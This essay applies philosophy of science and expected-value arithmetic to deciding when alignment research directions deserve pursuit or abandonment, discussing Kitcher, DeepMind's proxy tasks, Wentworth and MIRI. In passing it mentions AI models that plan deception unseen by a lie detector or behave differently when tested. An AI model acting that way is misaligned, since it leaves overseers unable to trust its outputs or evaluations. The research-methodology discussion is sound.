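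Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as the best one available) from pursuing it (working on it to see where it leads). In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Von Eckardt (1990) gives Laudan's rule for pursuit as follows. It is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any rival. Laudan measured progress by how well a tradition solves problems, because he thought scientists could not tell whether they were getting closer to the truth. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (Laudan, 1981), he adds that scientists often accept theories long before the evidence justifies believing them.

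This distinction applies well to alignment research. A company may reasonably use linear probes as monitors today while its researchers work on translating activations into text, which is less reliable but improving. But Laudan's rule depends on measuring the right kind of progress. Sparse autoencoders were worth pursuing in 2024 if judged by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, but Google DeepMind's team came to doubt that measure.

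### Spreading a community's bets

Lakatos and Laudan mostly discuss which programme is better. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community should often divide its effort even if everyone agrees on the answer. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

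where p is its chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances can be added. With N chemists in total, the best number to assign to the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For example, with ten chemists, k = 0.3, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the chance of finding the structure is 0.475 if all ten use the better method. The formula gives n ≈ 5.9, and putting six chemists on the better method and four on the other raises the chance to 0.627. The chance rises because those four add much more to the neglected method than they would to the crowded one.

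Kitcher doubts that Laudan's distinction removes the conflict between individual and community. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has reason to pursue the better-supported theory, since working on a less likely one will probably lead to more errors. Working on the less likely theory makes sense as a contribution to what the community will eventually know. His example is Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents.

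Ambition can produce a similar division without altruism. If each chemist wants to win a prize for the discovery, some will leave the crowded method, where more people compete for it. With the numbers above, they would settle at seven and three, which gives the community a 0.617 chance of making the discovery, almost the best possible.

Some methods achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. In Kitcher's model, a community too small to realise the full potential of even one such method does best by putting everyone on the better one. In a large community, a person who moves alone to a neglected method may achieve nothing, so a whole laboratory may have to move together. In a later model, from Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), a mixture of mavericks and followers works best in many fields, because the mavericks stimulate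 the followers to produce more. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* adds that moving scientists between methods is difficult in practice, so training and recruitment matter too.

### What a test is worth

A team deciding about its own direction can start with a simpler calculation. Suppose the direction would take 24 units of effort, has a 0.25 chance of working, and would be worth 100 units if it worked. The expected net value of going ahead is 0.25 × 100 − 24 = 1, so it is barely worth doing.

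Now suppose that a test using 1 unit of resources would show for certain whether the direction works. The team has a 0.25 chance of finding that it does and going on to gain 100 − 24 = 76, so testing first is worth 0.25 × 76 − 1 = 18. The test also lowers the chance of success below which the team should give up, from 0.24 to 1/76, or about 0.013. Between those two values, the test is worth running even though pursuing the direction without it is not.

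The test also makes the decision depend less on a guess. A team that can't tell whether the chance of success is 0.2 or 0.3 doesn't know whether going ahead without the test is worth −4 or 6. Testing first is worth 14.2 at 0.2 and 21.8 at 0.3, so it is the better choice in both cases.

Real tests make mistakes. Let p be the chance that the direction is workable, s the chance that a workable direction passes the test, and f the chance that an unworkable one passes. If the team goes ahead only after a pass, testing is worth

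V = 76ps − 24(1 − p)f − 1

The table uses p = 0.25 and the illustrative rates for weak and mature tools from the start of this report. A lenient test is one that an unworkable direction passes a fifth of the time.

| Test | s | f | Value of testing first | Chance that the direction is workable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Mature tools | 0.8 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 0.06 |
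| Weak tools | 0.3 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| Weak tools, lenient test | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.23 |

With weak tools, the test is still worth running, but a direction abandoned after failing it has almost a one in five chance of being workable. The weak, lenient test is hardly better than continuing without a test. A team that improves its test from weak to mature gains 9.5 units, so it could put several times the resources the test requires into better tools and still gain overall.

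A test has no value if the team would do the same thing whatever the result. If a team's initial estimate is above about 0.31, one failure with weak tools leaves the estimate above 0.24, so the team should go ahead anyway. It should skip the test and save the unit, or find a better test. With mature tools, a failure could justify stopping for any team whose initial estimate is below about 0.61.

### Research taste and written rules

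Nobody knows these probabilities for a new direction, so researchers rely on "research taste", their judgement about which problems and methods are worth the effort. Some have also written rules that limit how far a project can go on taste alone.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's interpretability team bases its rules on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a later goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team looks for another task if success on the current one would not make it more confident of reaching the goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some benchmarks but miss a model that plans its deception without writing it down.

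A proxy task can help a team reject individual methods while continuing the research direction. In one project that DeepMind's researchers supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. The team tried several unsuccessful methods, including one that altered the gradients, before finding that it could remove the unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

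Researchers who are exploring may not have a task yet. DeepMind's team advises them to set a time limit in advance, and aims for two weeks itself. Every few days they should ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. When the time is up, they should look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found, such as predicting how a particular change will affect a model's behaviour. If they find none but want to continue, they may extend the limit once. When today's models allow only very poor proxy tasks, the team usually prefers to wait for better models.

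A two-week limit on exploration is a practical answer to Feyerabend's objection that if researchers may wait for results, they may always wait a little longer. The limit is arbitrary, but a team that agrees on it beforehand can't keep extending it. Two weeks of exploration is a quick test with many false negatives, so it is useful for choosing among many possible projects but not for rejecting a whole direction.

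According to DeepMind's team, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. It takes an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising, and Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. One project began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in the activations seemed to correspond to that character. This led to the measurable task of making models harder to jailbreak by strengthening that direction. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has excellent taste and early access to new models, where there is more to find. DeepMind's team doubts that many readers are in the same position.

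In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with the task most likely to fail per unit of time. Suppose a project has two parts, and both must succeed. One takes 20 weeks and has a 60% chance of failing, or 3% per week. The other takes 2 weeks and has a 50% chance of failing, or 25% per week. Starting with the long part takes an average of 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 20.8 weeks before the project finishes or fails. Although the long part is more likely to fail overall, starting with the short part takes an average of only 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 weeks.

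Steinhardt's rule and DeepMind's limit can conflict. If the part most likely to make a project fail takes 20 weeks, two weeks of encouraging results on the easier parts are weak evidence that the project will work. A team in that position needs a smaller version of the difficult part that it can test early.

### How accurate is the judgement?

There is little direct evidence that research taste is accurate. DeepMind's experienced team was mostly wrong about how well probes built on sparse autoencoders would generalize. Its members now think they made significant tactical errors in 2024, and doubt they would have confidently changed their minds without proxy tasks.

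Lindsey's group has a better record, but its early access to new models makes it hard to tell how much of its success is due to research taste. Chen and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They found that AI agents did about as well without human researchers' proposals as with them. This is weak evidence against the researchers' taste, because the problems had clear scores that made it easy to recover from a poor start.

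Researchers who continue with a bad direction eventually learn that it was a mistake, but those who drop a good one usually don't unless someone else pursues it. To measure how well it judges directions, a team could write down each project's probability of success before starting and compare these forecasts with the results. It would also have to continue a few randomly chosen projects that it wanted to drop, to learn how many of them would have worked. This would take a lot of resources for long projects but is feasible for two-week ones, especially if AI agents do much of the work.

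### Staying with the wrong problem

Researchers may also persist with a direction because it is easy. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate and produces modest but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not debate matters.

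Wentworth also describes a habit of flinching. A researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin and turns back to an easier part within seconds. Only later does the researcher come up with reasons, such as that the easier version will still help a little. Wentworth suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD, because they are more likely to see how to start on the hard part.

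The argument about selection is the more convincing half because it doesn't depend on claims about what researchers think. Bob's modest results on easy problems are weak evidence that his direction is workable, since an unworkable one can also produce them. Alice has gone a few months without progress, but a beginner should expect that on a hard problem even if it has a solution. If funding depends on such results, the field will keep too many people like Bob and lose too many like Alice.

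Reviewers disagreed about the essay. One thought much of the supposed streetlighting was sensible prioritisation of solvable problems, and complained that Wentworth speculated about opponents' mental failings instead of answering their arguments. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

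Other critics objected to the example itself, arguing that no theorem rules out debate or eliciting latent knowledge, and that a theoretical objection to the worst case may not apply to the systems companies build. Khan and colleagues would not have run their successful experiment if researchers had dropped debate when theorists raised doubts. These critics think people who leave at the first serious objection are also avoiding a hard problem.

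Those who favour rejecting doubtful ideas early reply that very capable AI is certain to bring unforeseen problems, so a method that one surprise could break will fail in practice. They argue that nobody in a young field can prove that an idea will work or that it will fail, and that most people should move on from an unlikely one, leaving one or two on it in case the majority is wrong. In Kitcher's model, with ten people and the same k as before, leaving one or two on the less promising method is best if the main method is roughly 6 to 11 times as promising. Few people could estimate that ratio for two alignment directions, even roughly.

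The experiment by Khan and colleagues yielded a real finding that stopping early would not have, but it does not settle the dispute because it did not test the obfuscated arguments that worried theorists. The two sides mainly disagree about whether results on today's models will carry over to systems that people can no longer check. Bob's work should count as progress only to someone who thinks they will.

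### Giving up too soon

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, defends working on ideas that will probably fail. Its author would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wants more people to work on many of them. The essay cites Copernicus, whose system at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the one it replaced, and Einstein, who built on many failed attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism. The author expects different approaches to reveal different evidence, and most ideas to survive only in part.

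Examples of this kind come from ideas that succeeded. One reader pointed out that many bad ideas also looked bad from the start. Another noted that some problems have no solution. Mathematicians proved, for example, that no general formula using roots solves all fifth-degree equations. The same reader added that a community that assumes its problem is solvable should have a few people trying to prove it isn't. Kitcher's argument for pursuing a variety of methods doesn't rely on famous successes, but it requires some estimate of each method's chances.

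*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post from the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI safety, raises a related worry that people now admire quitting too much. The post was prompted by the closure of a charity that tried to improve foreign aid policy, after the announcement received unusually warm attention. The author had no strong opinion on whether the charity should have closed, but feared that people would learn to treat early setbacks as final. A project with a 20% chance of an enormous benefit will usually look like a failure at first, particularly if it depends on expertise and relationships that take years to build.

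A reader familiar with the charity incubator AIM replied that founders still close too few projects. The reader thought the decision should depend on whether the money and people would do more good elsewhere, even if the project might succeed. The reader would expect the most benefit from six charities founded together if the weakest two closed after two years and their staff and funds went to the best two. That is a closure rate of about 33%, roughly double AIM's actual rate. The author answered that the calculation can differ for a founder, who may find other funding or have skills that are less useful elsewhere.

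This rule is easier to apply to charities than to alignment research. An incubator can rank six charities after two years by how many people they help and at what cost. A funder has no common measure for comparing debate with interpretability, so a fixed closure rate would tend to remove whichever direction takes longest to show results, which is the kind Alice leaves in Wentworth's story. A fixed rate makes more sense within a direction, where several methods can compete on the same proxy task.

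### MIRI's 2020 decision

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, relied largely on judgement when it stopped pursuing the research directions it had begun in 2017. The work was partly a search for a foundation for AI systems that would be easier to understand and align than ordinary neural networks. In its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that this work had made limited progress and that its research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding more promising paths.

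MIRI's leaders compared three years of progress with what they had hoped for and concluded that continuing was unlikely to be worthwhile. They did not point to a failed experiment or an impossibility proof. Such a judgement can be sound, because in a direction without a proxy task, slow progress may be the only evidence available, and the people doing the work know most about it. Lakatos would also have approved of MIRI admitting its poor record.

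Outsiders could learn little from the statement, however, because MIRI had kept most of this research private, partly out of fear that the results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Readers could not tell whether the core idea, the methods or the team was at fault, or what would have to change before someone should try again. Lakatos wanted the scores of rival programmes to be public at all times, and MIRI did report its lack of success, but it did not publish most of the work behind that result.

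### Sunk costs, hidden failures and deadlines

A team that has worked on a direction for years may continue because it can't bear to waste the effort. This is the sunk cost fallacy, because only the remaining effort and the expected benefit should affect the decision. But past work can reduce the effort that remains. Suppose a project takes 24 units of effort, success is worth 100 units, and the team has used 14 when its estimate of the chance of success falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Finishing takes another 10 units for an expected benefit of 15, so the team should continue, although it would never have started at those odds. If the bad result means starting again with new tools, which would take 24 units, the team should stop, however much work it has already done.

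Researchers also count their skills as a reason to stay, but those skills may be more useful elsewhere than they think. DeepMind's team reports that its experience with activations and with testing competing explanations transferred well to problems outside traditional interpretability. The team therefore lost less by leaving than one might expect from the years it spent on sparse autoencoders.

Unpublished failures distort everyone's starting estimates. Suppose 20 teams try similar directions and five succeed. If all five successes are published but only three of the 15 failures are, a reader will see five successes in eight attempts and estimate the chance of success at 0.63 instead of 0.25. Going ahead will then seem worth about 38 units instead of 1. Michelson added to this problem in the 1880s by not publishing a correction after a French physicist pointed out the mistake in his first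 ether experiment. The work had received so little attention that he thought a correction wasn't worth the trouble. He returned to the experiment only after Lord Rayleigh told him about Lorentz's criticism.

Lakatos advised journals to reject papers from degenerating programmes, but he had in mind papers that merely repeat a position or explain away the evidence against it. A paper that reports a failure, with the model, data and metric that produced it, is part of the public record he asked for.

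Deadlines matter more in alignment than in most sciences, because many researchers think that methods will be useful only if they are ready before AI systems become too capable to control. DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. Conjecture assumed 5 to 15 years in its 2022 essay. If even a workable direction in the earlier example has only a 60% chance of being ready in time, the expected return falls from 25 to 15, so going ahead loses 9 units. Running a perfect test first, and doing the work only if the test succeeds, is still worth 8 units.

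Short deadlines also affect the choice between stopping and waiting. Suppose a team has only weak tools now but expects mature ones next year, and the delay adds a 10% chance that a successful result will come too late. The team has three options:

- Test now and stop for good after a failure: worth 4.3.
- Wait a year and test once with mature tools: worth 11.8.
- Test now and, after a failure, test again next year: worth 12.3.

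Most of the value comes from the second test, so a team that treats its first failure as final loses about 8 units. The calculation assumes that the two tests would fail for separate reasons. If the team would use the same faulty metric both times, better tools would add much less, and the team should replace the metric before waiting for them.
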